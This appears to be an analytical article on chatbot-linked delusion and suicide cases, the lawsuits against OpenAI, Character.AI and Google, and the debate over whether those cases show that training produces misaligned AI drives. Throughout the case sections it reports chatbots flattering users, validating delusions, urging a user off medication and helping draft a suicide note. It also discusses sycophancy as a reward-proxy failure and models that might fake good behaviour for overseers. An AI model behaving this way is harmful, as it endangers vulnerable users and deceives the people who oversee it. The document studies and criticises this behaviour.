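# Chatbot-induced psychosis as evidence for existential risk from AI, and the charge of opportunism

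## What happened in the chatbot delusion and suicide cases

Chatbot psychosis, or AI psychosis, is a journalistic term, not a diagnosis, for delusions that begin or worsen while a person is using a chatbot heavily. The term spread in mid-2025, when journalists reported on people who believed that ChatGPT was conscious, that it had chosen them for a mission, or that they had made a world-changing discovery with its help. Some of them were admitted to psychiatric wards, and a few died. In the same period, parents sued chatbot companies over teenagers who had killed themselves after months of confiding in a chatbot. Public debate tends to group these suicides with the delusion cases, although despair and delusion are different conditions.

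Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, cite these cases as early signs that developers cannot control what they make. Critics answer that the cases are consumer tragedies for which a company is to blame. Some add that it is opportunistic to use the deaths in an argument about superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans at all or nearly all mental tasks.

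### The older quarrel

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2000, and Soares is its president. Its staff spent years on the theory of making very capable AI safe, and now mostly campaign for an international halt to developing superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares are part of a wider group of risk advocates, who argue publicly that advanced AI poses an existential risk. AI-ethics critics, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, have long argued that such talk draws attention away from the harm companies do with AI now, such as through biased software or badly paid data work. The dispute intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for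 a pause in training the largest models, and Bender, Gebru and two co-authors objected that it focused on imagined future minds. The chatbot cases complicate this dispute because the harm is happening now and risk advocates are among those citing it.

### How a chatbot learns to please

A chatbot starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on an enormous body of human writing to predict each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) from the words before it. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the numbers to make the words that actually came next slightly more likely. After trillions of words, the network can continue almost any kind of text, including a legal brief, a love letter or a thread on a conspiracy forum.

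That does not yet make it a usable assistant, so developers pay people to write sample answers and then to compare pairs of the model's answers to the same question. They use these comparisons to train another model to predict which answers people will prefer, and they adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with that predictor. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Companies can also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users. Developers choose the texts, the raters, the scoring and a set of written instructions, but nobody writes the chatbot's replies to particular users in advance.

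Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. The ratings used in training are a likely source of it. If raters give higher marks to answers that praise their business plans, training pushes the model towards praise. Nothing in the procedure itself separates what pleased the rater from what would have helped. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model behind many of that year's cases, so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days, according to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026). In the same investigation, which ran in The Observer, the neuropsychiatrist Tom Pollak of King's College London says that the companies control the "dials of belief". He includes sycophancy among these dials, along with a chatbot's memory, personalisation and emotional expressiveness.

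Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what its developers, or people generally, want. A chatbot that feeds a delusion when its developers wanted it to help is misaligned in this sense. People disagree about, among other things, whether the developers cared enough about it helping users.

### The cases cited most

The evidence is uneven. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks survived and gave journalists very long transcripts. Adam Raine's family and its lawyers chose the excerpts of his logs that are public, and the full logs are under seal in court. There is little evidence about the earliest case beyond what a widow showed a newspaper.

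**Pierre (2023).** The Belgian newspaper La Libre reported in March 2023 that a man it called Pierre, a health researcher in his thirties with two children, had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a character on the app Chai. He was already deeply anxious about climate change. In messages his widow shared, Eliza expressed jealous love for him and told him that his wife and children were dead. According to his widow, he eventually asked whether Eliza would save the planet if he gave up his life. His widow believes he would still be alive without the chatbot. Chai's founders added a crisis notice to the app after his death. One of them, Thomas Rialan, told the magazine Vice that it would be wrong to blame the underlying language model, because Chai had tuned it to be more emotional and engaging.

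Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become infatuated with a Character.AI persona modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and had confided suicidal thoughts to it. Shortly before his death the persona urged him to "come home", according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026). The Bureau also writes that the character never de-escalated, which seems too strong. In an exchange that The New York Times printed in October 2024, the persona objected to his talk of suicide and said it would not let him hurt himself, though it did so in role, as a lover pleading not to lose him. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, his mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that the app caused an addiction and a steep decline in his mental health, and that he died less than a year after he began to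 use it. He had been diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child, and a therapist he saw in the months before his death added diagnoses of anxiety and a mood disorder. The app's maker, Character Technologies, denied the allegations in court before it settled.

**Alexander Taylor (2025).** Taylor, a 35-year-old in Florida, had diagnoses of bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. Kashmir Hill told his story in The New York Times in June 2025, relying largely on transcripts and his father Kent's account. Taylor had used ChatGPT for years without trouble. In March 2025 he began writing a novel with it, the conversations turned to AI sentience, and he fell in love with an entity he called Juliet. When he addressed Juliet, ChatGPT replied that she could hear him. In April he decided that OpenAI had killed her. He asked ChatGPT for personal information about the company's executives and wrote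 of bloodshed in San Francisco. When his father told him that the AI was an echo chamber, Taylor punched him. Kent called the police, then called again to warn them that his son was mentally ill and ask them to bring non-lethal weapons. While waiting for the police, Taylor wrote to ChatGPT that he was dying that day and wanted to talk to Juliet. This time ChatGPT told him he was not alone and offered crisis resources. He charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead.

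The safeguard did work in the last conversation, but that was weeks after ChatGPT had been playing along with Juliet. Surprisingly often, people who cite the case leave out one of these two facts, along with his diagnoses.

**Eugene Torres (2025).** Hill's article opens with Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan who asked ChatGPT about the idea that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot developed the idea into a story about him. It told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine, and have "minimal interaction" with other people, and he mostly did so. When he asked whether he could fly if he believed it with his whole soul, ChatGPT said he could. The transcript for a single week is more than 2,000 pages long. When he accused ChatGPT of lying, it agreed, claimed to have done the same to twelve other people, and said he was the one person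 who could expose it. Torres came to believe that story too. He and his mother told the newspaper that he had no history of illness that might cause breaks with reality, though he had been prescribed medication for sleep and anxiety. OpenAI replied that it was working to understand and reduce the ways ChatGPT might unintentionally reinforce or amplify existing negative behaviour.

The confession is weak evidence of any plan, because a model that has learned to agree with its user will accept the accusation that it is manipulative as readily as it accepts the simulation theory. ChatGPT also had no way of getting information about twelve other people.

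**Allan Brooks (2025).** Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, spent about 300 hours talking with ChatGPT over three weeks in May 2025. He became convinced that he and ChatGPT had invented a new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting online payments. According to The New York Times, which analysed the whole conversation that August, he asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him every time. He stopped believing it after he described it to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which put the chance that it was true near zero. He had no history of mental illness. Although this is the best-documented case, clinicians disagree about whether "psychosis" is the right word for it. A psychiatrist who read parts of the transcript for the newspaper saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic.

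**Adam Raine (2025).** Raine, a 16-year-old in southern California, began using ChatGPT for homework help in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. In transcripts quoted by Tuquero (2025) for PolitiFact, he wrote that ChatGPT was his only friend, except perhaps his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam he was allowed to see, whereas it had "seen it all". When Raine wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT advised against it. Five days before his death, it told him that he did not owe his parents survival and offered to help with a suicide note. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that it also gave him information about methods. *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) quotes their complaint, which describes his death as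 "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

OpenAI calls the death a tragedy and denies responsibility for it. In its court filings, it argues that Raine had risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he broke terms of use that forbid using the product for self-harm, and that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. It also objects that the published excerpts are selective.

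The two sides' numbers do not contradict each other. Arshad gives 213 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT, along with 377 messages that OpenAI's systems classed as self-harm content. A message that recommends a hotline also mentions suicide, so the 1,275 figure cannot show how often the chatbot encouraged him. Nor do 100 referrals undo the replies in between. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Tuquero that naming a hotline while the conversation carries on does not interrupt the harm. OpenAI's software was flagging the messages and the conversation still continued, which seems hard to explain away.

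### The lawsuits up to December 2026

Garcia sued over Setzer's death in October 2024, and her case produced the first important ruling. Character Technologies and Google asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway largely refused. One issue was strict product liability, under which a maker is liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes Conway's holding that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She also let claims against Google and the app's two founders proceed, as Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, pointed out. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's facts as given, so the ruling did not establish that the app caused Setzer's death.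 By July 2026 Character.AI had told the Bureau that it had settled all the claims families had brought over alleged injuries to minors, so no jury will decide whether the app caused his death.

The Raines sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on 6 November, four over suicides and three by users who survived, including Brooks. Harrison Dupré describes two of the deaths in *ChatGPT's Dark Side Encouraged Wave of Suicides, Grieving Families Say*. The family of Zane Shamblin, 23, alleges that ChatGPT glorified suicide in a final four-hour conversation and recommended a crisis line only once. Joe Ceccanti, 48, began by asking for help with a building project at home in Oregon. He had no earlier psychotic illness, according to his wife, Kate Fox, but he suffered two breakdowns and was hospitalised against his will before he died.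 Another of the seven plaintiffs, Jacob Irwin, says that ChatGPT persuaded him that he had found a way to bend time. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support.

In February 2026 a California court brought twelve such cases together in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Brooks's suit among them. A related case about a man who killed his mother and then himself is proceeding separately in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg declined in April to dismiss or pause it. His reason was that the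 state cases would not resolve every claim, so the decision is not a finding on whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

Google also faces lawsuits over its chatbot, Gemini. Early in 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, sued the company, alleging that Gemini drew his son into an elaborate delusional world and eventually coached him through suicide. The court set a first case conference for 2 June, according to AI Law Wiki. Google has expressed sympathy for the affected families and says it develops its safeguards with mental health professionals. On 4 November lawyers for a 13-year-old girl filed another suit over Gemini, which she had come across through Google search on a school laptop. They allege in EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that it diagnosed her with severe disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from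 her family.

The state of Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. The main charge is that OpenAI made false claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states accuse the company of encouraging suicide, paranoia and delusion, and they treat sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. Alongside these consumer harms, the same complaints raise loss of control over AI, citing "rogue" agents and OpenAI's admissions about the incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

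Families filed further suits in San Francisco that week. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law (2026) says that he had no history of mental health problems, and alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. By 1 December the San Francisco proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). These suits raise the same issue that Conway faced in Florida. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and so falls outside strict product liability. The families answer that the company chose to put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, and that this choice is a product defect. The question was still undecided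 at the start of December.

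## How Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the cases to uncontrollable AI

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from these cases that nobody chose the chatbot's behaviour and that OpenAI could not easily get rid of it. The families suing OpenAI argue nearly the opposite, that the company chose emotional intimacy over safety. Yudkowsky first made his argument in a thread on X in June 2025, in response to Kashmir Hill's article about Torres and Taylor. In August he and Soares expanded on it in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares then applied it to Adam Raine's death in a Guardian interview published about a week before the book (Dan Milmo, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*, 2025). He said that ChatGPT's makers had not meant it to treat a teenager that way, and that this pointed to a basic problem with controlling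 the technology.

Neither of them numbers the steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can recognise text that would deepen a person's delusion or despair.
2. If someone asks whether it should write such text to a vulnerable person, it answers that it should not.
3. In long conversations with vulnerable people, it writes such text anyway.
4. Its developers did not want this, and they tried to stop it with only partial success.
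5. So training does not reliably give a model the aims its developers had in mind. It produces drives that only loosely match those aims.
6. In a system far more capable than people, a mismatch of that kind would be catastrophic.

Anyone with the transcripts can check many of the argument's claims about chatbots in 2025. The inference that chatbots have drives is harder to check, because nobody can yet reliably determine a model's aims from its billions of parameters. The step to catastrophe depends on further claims about superintelligence that the chatbot cases have no bearing on.

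### What the model knows

In his opening post, which was about Taylor, Yudkowsky wrote that ChatGPT had talked a man into insanity and that whatever is inside it "knew enough about humans to know it was deepening someone's insanity". His reason is that language models are good at telling what kind of conversation they are in, and messages from a man calling on a woman named Juliet to come out of a chat window are easy to recognise as abnormal.

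The post leaves out Taylor's diagnoses, and "talked into insanity" is a stronger claim than the transcripts support. Yudkowsky then mentioned reports of people with no psychiatric history, which are better evidence for that claim.

It is easy to check that chatbots can identify the right behaviour. When asked, ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, readily agree that they should not push people towards psychosis, and they can describe how to avoid it. Soares gave an example to the podcaster Spencer Greenberg in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). If a model is asked whether it should tell someone with symptoms of psychosis to get some sleep or that they are the chosen one, it will recommend sleep, but in an actual conversation it may tell the person that they are the chosen one.

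Allan Brooks's case is Yudkowsky and Soares's best evidence here. Gemini had helped talk him out of his theory, but New York Times reporters tested it and found that it could slip into the same kind of delusional talk. The If Anyone Builds It supplement presents this as proof that a model's knowledge of right and wrong has no straightforward connection to its behaviour.

Text prediction offers another explanation. After three weeks of transcript in which ChatGPT hails one breakthrough after another, more praise is the likely continuation. The model may no longer recognise the delusion by then, in which case "knows better" describes a fresh conversation and not the one with Brooks. Soares partly answers this in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, where he told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that if you give the model the context and ask whether it should be saying such things,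 it says no. He did not say how often this happens or how much of the conversation the model was given.

If the model recognises the harm and continues, that suggests its aims are wrong. If long conversations weaken its ability to recognise the harm, its judgement is defective. That is alarming in a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it is weaker evidence about the model's aims.

Raine's case fits the argument a little differently, since he was in despair, not deluded. The flags on his messages show that OpenAI's software could detect what was happening, although the model that wrote the replies may not have raised those flags.

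### The inner actress

Yudkowsky says that a chatbot "knew" something and did the opposite, so he needs to explain who or what knew it. He pictures an inner actress playing the role of the friendly assistant that answers the user. The actress is the unknown process inside the model that produces the assistant's lines, and she need not share the assistant's opinions. He links this to an image popular among AI researchers, a shapeless monster called a shoggoth (from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories) that wears a smiling mask.

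This picture explains why Yudkowsky is unimpressed when a chatbot professes kindness. He says that what a model writes about its own preferences is not even weak evidence of what it prefers, though its behavior may be. To find out whether a model prefers talking to people with delusions, he would give it a chance to encourage or refute a delusion and watch what it does, rather than ask it.

This is consistent with relying on the model's statement that feeding delusions is wrong, because the argument uses that statement only to show what information the model has. A con man's explanation of why fraud is wrong shows that he understands fraud, but it isn't taken as a sign that he is honest.

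Yudkowsky calls the actress picture "surely an incredible oversimplification" and defends it only as better than taking the mask at face value. He writes that the actress will not relate to her lines as a person relates to their own words, and that the thing inside the model may not have a unified enough memory to "know" anything. Further down the thread he says he thinks ChatGPT is knowingly driving people crazy, but by this he means only that it has enough information to compare what it is doing with what it recites about medical ethics. He cannot guess whether it ever makes the comparison, and asks why it would.

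That is a long way from the ordinary meaning of "knowingly". A doctor who knowingly harms a patient has put the two things together. The supplement makes a stronger claim than the thread on this point. One of its headings says that the AI knows better and "just doesn't care", though the text below puts "understand" in quotation marks. The supplement does reject the idea that ChatGPT wants to cause as much psychosis as possible. If it did, Yudkowsky and Soares point out, it might have got a hedge fund manager it had won over to pay lots of vulnerable people to chat with it, and nothing like that has happened. They see local behaviour that pushes towards delusion, but no strategy behind it.

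### Whether OpenAI tried to stop it

The argument also depends on the behaviour being unwanted. Yudkowsky and Soares rely mainly on OpenAI's reaction to the flattering GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025. OpenAI said the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions in ways the company had not intended. Within three days it had rewritten the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. The new prompt replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI also said it was changing its training methods. When it released GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on tests designed to provoke them.

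Yudkowsky and Soares report these efforts and say that they were not enough. They write that ChatGPT was still obsequious on 19 August and that most of the cases they list came well after the April fix. But newspapers often reported a case months after the conversations in it, so a case reported after the fix may have begun before it. Raine died before the fix, and Taylor's belief in Juliet took hold in March and April. Brooks's case supports their claim better, because his three weeks with ChatGPT were in May.

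Soares put it more strongly to Greenberg, saying that OpenAI could only ask the model nicely to stop flattering users. In fact the company also withdrew the update, but that arguably supports his and Yudkowsky's broader point that developers grow AIs rather than craft them. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a fault to a line of code and correct it. OpenAI had no such line to find, so it restored an earlier version and continued training. Soares's other example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk thought it too "woke" and had it retrained a little, and it began calling itself MechaHitler.

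*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, includes a chapter-by-chapter restatement of the book and adds that encouraging psychosis clearly violates OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The Model Spec shows what OpenAI officially wanted, but not what the company was willing to tolerate to keep users.

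### From behaviour to drives

Soares uses the idea of proxy goals to argue that a model that can recognise the harm but causes it anyway, against its makers' wishes, has drives of its own. A proxy goal is something that training rewards because it usually accompanies what the developers want, as a user's approval usually accompanies real help.

He explained to Greenberg how this might happen. If none of the people rating answers during training are sliding into psychosis, then for nearly all of them a pleasing answer is much the same as a helpful one, and their ratings can't separate the two. Flattery may be easier for the model to learn. Nobody notices that it has learned to flatter until it keeps doing so with someone like Brooks, whom pleasing answers don't help.

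His favourite comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them do it by steering them to nourishing food. The taste was only a stand-in for nourishment, but an observer at the time would have thought that humans wanted to be healthy. Humans later invented ice cream, and also birth control, even though their drives had evolved because they led to reproduction.

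Greenberg objected that developers had gained much better control over their models between GPT-3 and GPT-5. Soares replied that this progress does not help decide between two theories. One is that developers are learning to make AI care about the right things. The other is that AI cares about strange things that happen to overlap with the right ones during training. Both theories predict a chatbot that is helpful nearly all the time and gets more helpful as it gets smarter, so their predictions differ only in unusual cases, such as the psychosis cases.

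Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the reasoning clearer:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | strange drives) ÷ P(evidence | right aims)

Each P is the probability of seeing the evidence if that theory is true. A good answer to a tax question is about equally likely under both theories, so the ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Soares thinks the ratio is above 1 when a chatbot tells a sleepless man he is the chosen one.

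The cases probably support Yudkowsky and Soares's theory over a friendlier one, but how strongly depends on what the friendlier theory implies about failures. Someone who believes that training gives a model roughly the right aims, with the worst mistakes in situations that were rare in training, would also expect a few disasters among hundreds of millions of users. For that person the cases are only mild evidence. Soares's wording is compatible with this, since he calls them "some evidence". He also bases his conclusion on the evolutionary comparison and on theoretical arguments about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training.

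Mounk also suggested that the model was only doing what it had been trained to do, which was to please the user. Soares agreed that this was probably how the flattery arose. But he said users often give a thumbs down to flattery as heavy as GPT-4o's, so the model had gone beyond even what it was rewarded for. He also thought that a system with conflicting drives to please people and obey safety rules would produce some mixture of the two. It would not tell a user that he didn't need sleep and that Sam Altman was coming to his house tomorrow. People would be skeptical of a therapist who said such things and then explained that they had felt torn.

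Soares told Mounk he was arguing only that the model had "weird desires for strange proxies", something like wanting junk food instead of a meal. He said several times that he was not accusing it of malice.

The weirdness of the chatbots' behavior matters to Soares and Yudkowsky as much as the harm. They think AI researchers' last hope is that models trained on human writing will end up with roughly human values. They argue that a human-like mind that went wrong would go wrong in human ways, and that these chatbots go wrong in ways that aren't human. Another page of the supplement, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, lists many strange incidents and concludes that they look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts.

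One item on that list, the case of Geoff Lewis, fits the theory poorly. Lewis, an investor in OpenAI, alarmed colleagues in July 2025 with posts about a shadowy organisation that he said he had uncovered with ChatGPT's help. Wilkins's *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* reports a simpler explanation from the programmer Jeremy Howard. ChatGPT's training data included the SCP wiki, more than 30 million words of collaborative horror fiction in the form of secret case files. Lewis had used phrases that resembled it, and ChatGPT continued in the same style. Text predictors normally behave this way, and they need no drive beyond prediction to do so. Soares might reply that prediction is itself the unwanted drive, since he explains invented legal citations that way, but then calling the drive "alien" adds very little to the explanation.

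### The claim against alignment by default

Alignment by default is the view that ordinary training on human text and human feedback produces well-behaved AI without any special solution. Its supporters often point to how current models behave. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* defends this view with the example of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which it describes as so strongly aligned that it resists attempts to make it harmful. The post asks why models would suddenly start thinking about taking over when they never have so far.

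Yudkowsky says in his thread that the psychosis cases falsify this view. He writes that its supporters had told people to talk to the models and see how nice they were, and that models were now talking people into insanity and trying to keep them there. He accuses the supporters of treating a model's growing understanding of human preferences as growing concern for those preferences. GPT-4o, for example, understood people well enough to see what they wanted to hear.

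Yudkowsky concludes that alignment by default is false, at least insofar as it describes a coherent state of affairs at all. In a Hacker News discussion preserved by frontpage, a commenter turned that qualification into a dilemma. The commenter was responding to an essay that had called it lazy to cast AI as the main culprit, and thought the essay had missed Yudkowsky's point. The commenter argued that alignment by default fails either way, because either the models are not coherent enough to count as aligned in any meaningful sense, or they are coherent and are feeding many people's delusions in a way we would call grossly immoral in a human.

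The commenter admits that there may be other possibilities, and some of them are quite ordinary. Alignment could come in degrees, so that a model behaves decently in most conversations and badly in a few. A model could also be coherent for twenty minutes but become incoherent over three weeks. Most people would hesitate to call such a system either meaninglessly incoherent or grossly immoral.

Yudkowsky's example of GPT-4o refutes alignment by default if that means ordinary training can be relied on to produce a model that treats people well, since a single counterexample is enough. It does not refute the milder view that ordinary training mostly works and is improving, because a mostly reliable method still fails sometimes. Nor does it answer the question about takeover in the Claude 3 Opus post, which concerns something GPT-4o did not do. Still, people who said "just talk to them" offered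 pleasant conversation as evidence, so they cannot reasonably dismiss conversations that went horribly.

### John, and what the argument leaves out

The obvious objection is that these people would have broken down anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that ChatGPT was approaching 200 million daily users in August 2025, and that about 3 per cent of people have a psychotic episode at some point. With that many users, even hundreds of cases might be coincidence. In the frontpage discussion, another commenter made a similar objection, saying that the users were already insane and that Yudkowsky was now a crackpot for suggesting otherwise.

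The supplement responds with the example of a man called John. John says that inflaming psychosis is bad, even in people predisposed to it, and that flattering such people and telling them they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe inflames it. He then flatters his friends who are close to psychosis and tells them they are geniuses. Plainly, nobody should give John an enormous amount of power, even if his friends were already fragile or he spends the rest of the week helping people with their tax returns.

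This answers the objection by shifting attention from what happened to the user to what the chatbot did, which the transcripts record directly. Soares's language is sometimes less careful. He spoke to Milmo of AIs engaging with teenagers in a way that "drives them to suicide", a causal claim that the argument doesn't need and that OpenAI disputes in court.

The comparison with John is weaker as evidence about drives. We think ill of John because he is one person with one memory, so he must have noticed the gap between what he says and what he does. Yudkowsky has already warned that a model may lack that kind of unity. If John lacked it too, he might be absent-minded, or might become a different person over a long evening. We still would not give him power, so the practical advice stands, but we could no longer infer a hidden motive from his behaviour.

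Yudkowsky and Soares are judging how the chatbots behaved, so they do not claim that AI does more harm than good. They mention chatbots that helped with diagnoses after doctors were stumped. Yudkowsky wrote that there is no "on net" in his judgement, because a human who behaved as the chatbots did in these cases would be a bad human, whatever good they did elsewhere. For the same reason, he and Soares reject the idea that small harms now simply mean larger harms later. Soares told Greenberg it would be silly to argue that "AIs have caused some bad effects, and so they're bad".

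The argument depends on the behaviour being repeatable, not on the number of victims. This is why the supplement stresses that the stories in different newspapers hardly overlap and that they involve more than one company's chatbot. A thousand deaths would not make the inference that chatbots have drives much stronger than ten would. A complete transcript from a survivor, such as Brooks's, supports it better than most of the deaths do.

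### What they predicted

In the June thread, Yudkowsky expected that companies would soon stop chatbots from overtly driving visibly disturbed people further into madness. But sycophancy had continued after OpenAI withdrew the crudest flattery, and he thought chatbots would likewise keep driving users insane in subtler ways.

In the August supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the incidence of psychosis to fall, because it is visible and bad for the companies' reputation, and current techniques are good at suppressing visible symptoms. They give the companies a decent chance of eventually getting it under control, and say they would not be surprised to see it mostly solved. After that, they predict that new oddities will appear as developers remove the old ones, until AIs become smart enough to fake the behaviour that engineers are looking for. In October, Soares told Greenberg that every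 tool developers have only hides such problems.

These predictions are hard to disprove. If chatbots keep feeding delusions, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that the companies cannot control them, and if the chatbots stop, that the companies have hidden the symptom and left the cause. The claim that the problem will recur could fail, but they do not say how subtle a recurrence can be and still count, or by when it should appear. A model that stayed honest with deluded users through weeks of conversation, even in situations its developers never trained it for, ought to trouble them.

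Yudkowsky and Soares had already conceded in August 2025 that a fix was likely. They therefore cannot rest their whole case on the lack of one, and a better chatbot would not be enough to refute them.

### Weaker versions

Some people who worry about AI draw a smaller lesson from the same events, about persuasion. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a magazine review of the book, says that today's AI systems are not very smart but sometimes convince users that the users have made great discoveries. If so, a much smarter system might be far more persuasive. This argument doesn't depend on what a chatbot is aiming at, and it would hold even if OpenAI had designed all of the flattery.

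In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also treat breakdowns in people with no known risk factors as a small amount of evidence about how easily AI might manipulate healthy humans. Yudkowsky said something similar about Geoff Lewis, who he thought had been "eaten by ChatGPT". Wilkins reports that he granted Lewis was probably unusually susceptible for the manager of a two-billion-dollar fund, and called the episode "a small iota of bad news" about ChatGPT's power to produce such states. He added that it contradicted the comfortable idea that this happens only to people of low status. Unlike the main argument, this one depends on whether the chatbot caused the breakdown. If Lewis would have come to believe in a shadowy organisation without ChatGPT, his case is no evidence of ChatGPT's power to persuade.

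The states that sued OpenAI in 2026 also discuss delusions and loss of control together, but they reason differently. If they prove that the company set out to manipulate its users, they will undercut Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which depends on OpenAI not having intended this.

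## The AI-ethics reply that these are product harms with a company to blame

Whether OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to behave as it did matters a great deal to Yudkowsky and Soares, but much less to Emily Bender, the linguist who objected to the 2023 pause letter. She holds that OpenAI is responsible for what the product does to people because it designed and released it. Bender usually makes this case with Alex Hanna, a sociologist and director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. They wrote *The AI Con* (2025) and host the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*.

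### A set of design choices

Bender and Decca Muldowney, who also writes for the newsletter, discussed Adam Raine's death in *Are We Supposed to Celebrate Lethal Technology?* (Muldowney and Bender, 2025), a week after his parents sued OpenAI. They were angriest about the statement OpenAI had just published on its safeguards, in which the company wrote of its deep responsibility to help people "as the world adapts to this new technology". They thought this made ChatGPT sound like a natural phenomenon the public had to get used to, when it was "a set of design choices made by OpenAI itself".

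Muldowney and Bender then ask for details missing from OpenAI's statement. OpenAI said that experts had guided it, but named none. It said that GPT-5 gave 25 per cent fewer "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies, but not how many such replies there had been. It also said that software and human reviewers look for dangerous conversations. They ask who labels the examples used to build that software, how the work affects those people, and how many languages the reviewers can read.

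The complaint about the missing baseline is fair, because a cut of a quarter could mean going from four bad replies in a hundred to three, or from four in a million to three. Muldowney and Bender go further and say that a single bad reply in an emergency is enough of a red flag. Their example is ChatGPT's advice to Raine not to leave a sign that his family might find. No human helpline could meet that standard over millions of calls. But a helpline whose worker gave that advice would expect an investigation, and its managers could not avoid it by pointing to the calls that went well.

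*The AI Con* describes an earlier case in which it was clear who made the decision. After helpline staff at NEDA, an American eating disorder charity, formed a union, NEDA laid them off and tried to replace them with a chatbot called Tessa. Tessa began giving users tips for losing weight, and the charity had to withdraw it. Bender and Hanna describe this as an employer trying to replace people's work with a poorly tested program, though one could also call Tessa misaligned.

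The design choices begin well before anyone tunes a model for flattery. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) treats the chatbot as one design among several and discusses alternatives, such as systems that people don't converse with. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, a podcast interview from autumn 2025, Bender accepted that automatic transcription can be a reasonable use of automation, since the user can check the transcript, but she saw no reasonable use for chatbots like ChatGPT. Alexander Taylor probably would not have fallen in love with a transcription program. On this view, responsibility lies more with whoever decided that a text predictor should call itself "I" and keep the conversation going than with the predictor.

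### Text with no speaker

Bender's account of chatbots comes from linguistics. A word has a form, its spelling or sound, and people use that form to mean something. Fluent speakers nearly always encounter the two together, so they stop noticing the difference. Bender told KQED that a language model has only the forms, and readers supply the meaning. In the 2023 Scientific American essay *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Hanna and Bender compared such models to enormous versions of the Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. People phrase their input as a question, then read the output as an answer.

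This view removes the puzzle that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts from. ChatGPT's praise for Allan Brooks may have been only the likely continuation of his transcript, and on Bender's view its sensible answers about psychosis are likely continuations too. If so, neither kind of text states a belief, and the chatbot had no better judgement to go against. Muldowney and Bender do not mention Yudkowsky or Soares, so this is only what their view implies about "knows better".

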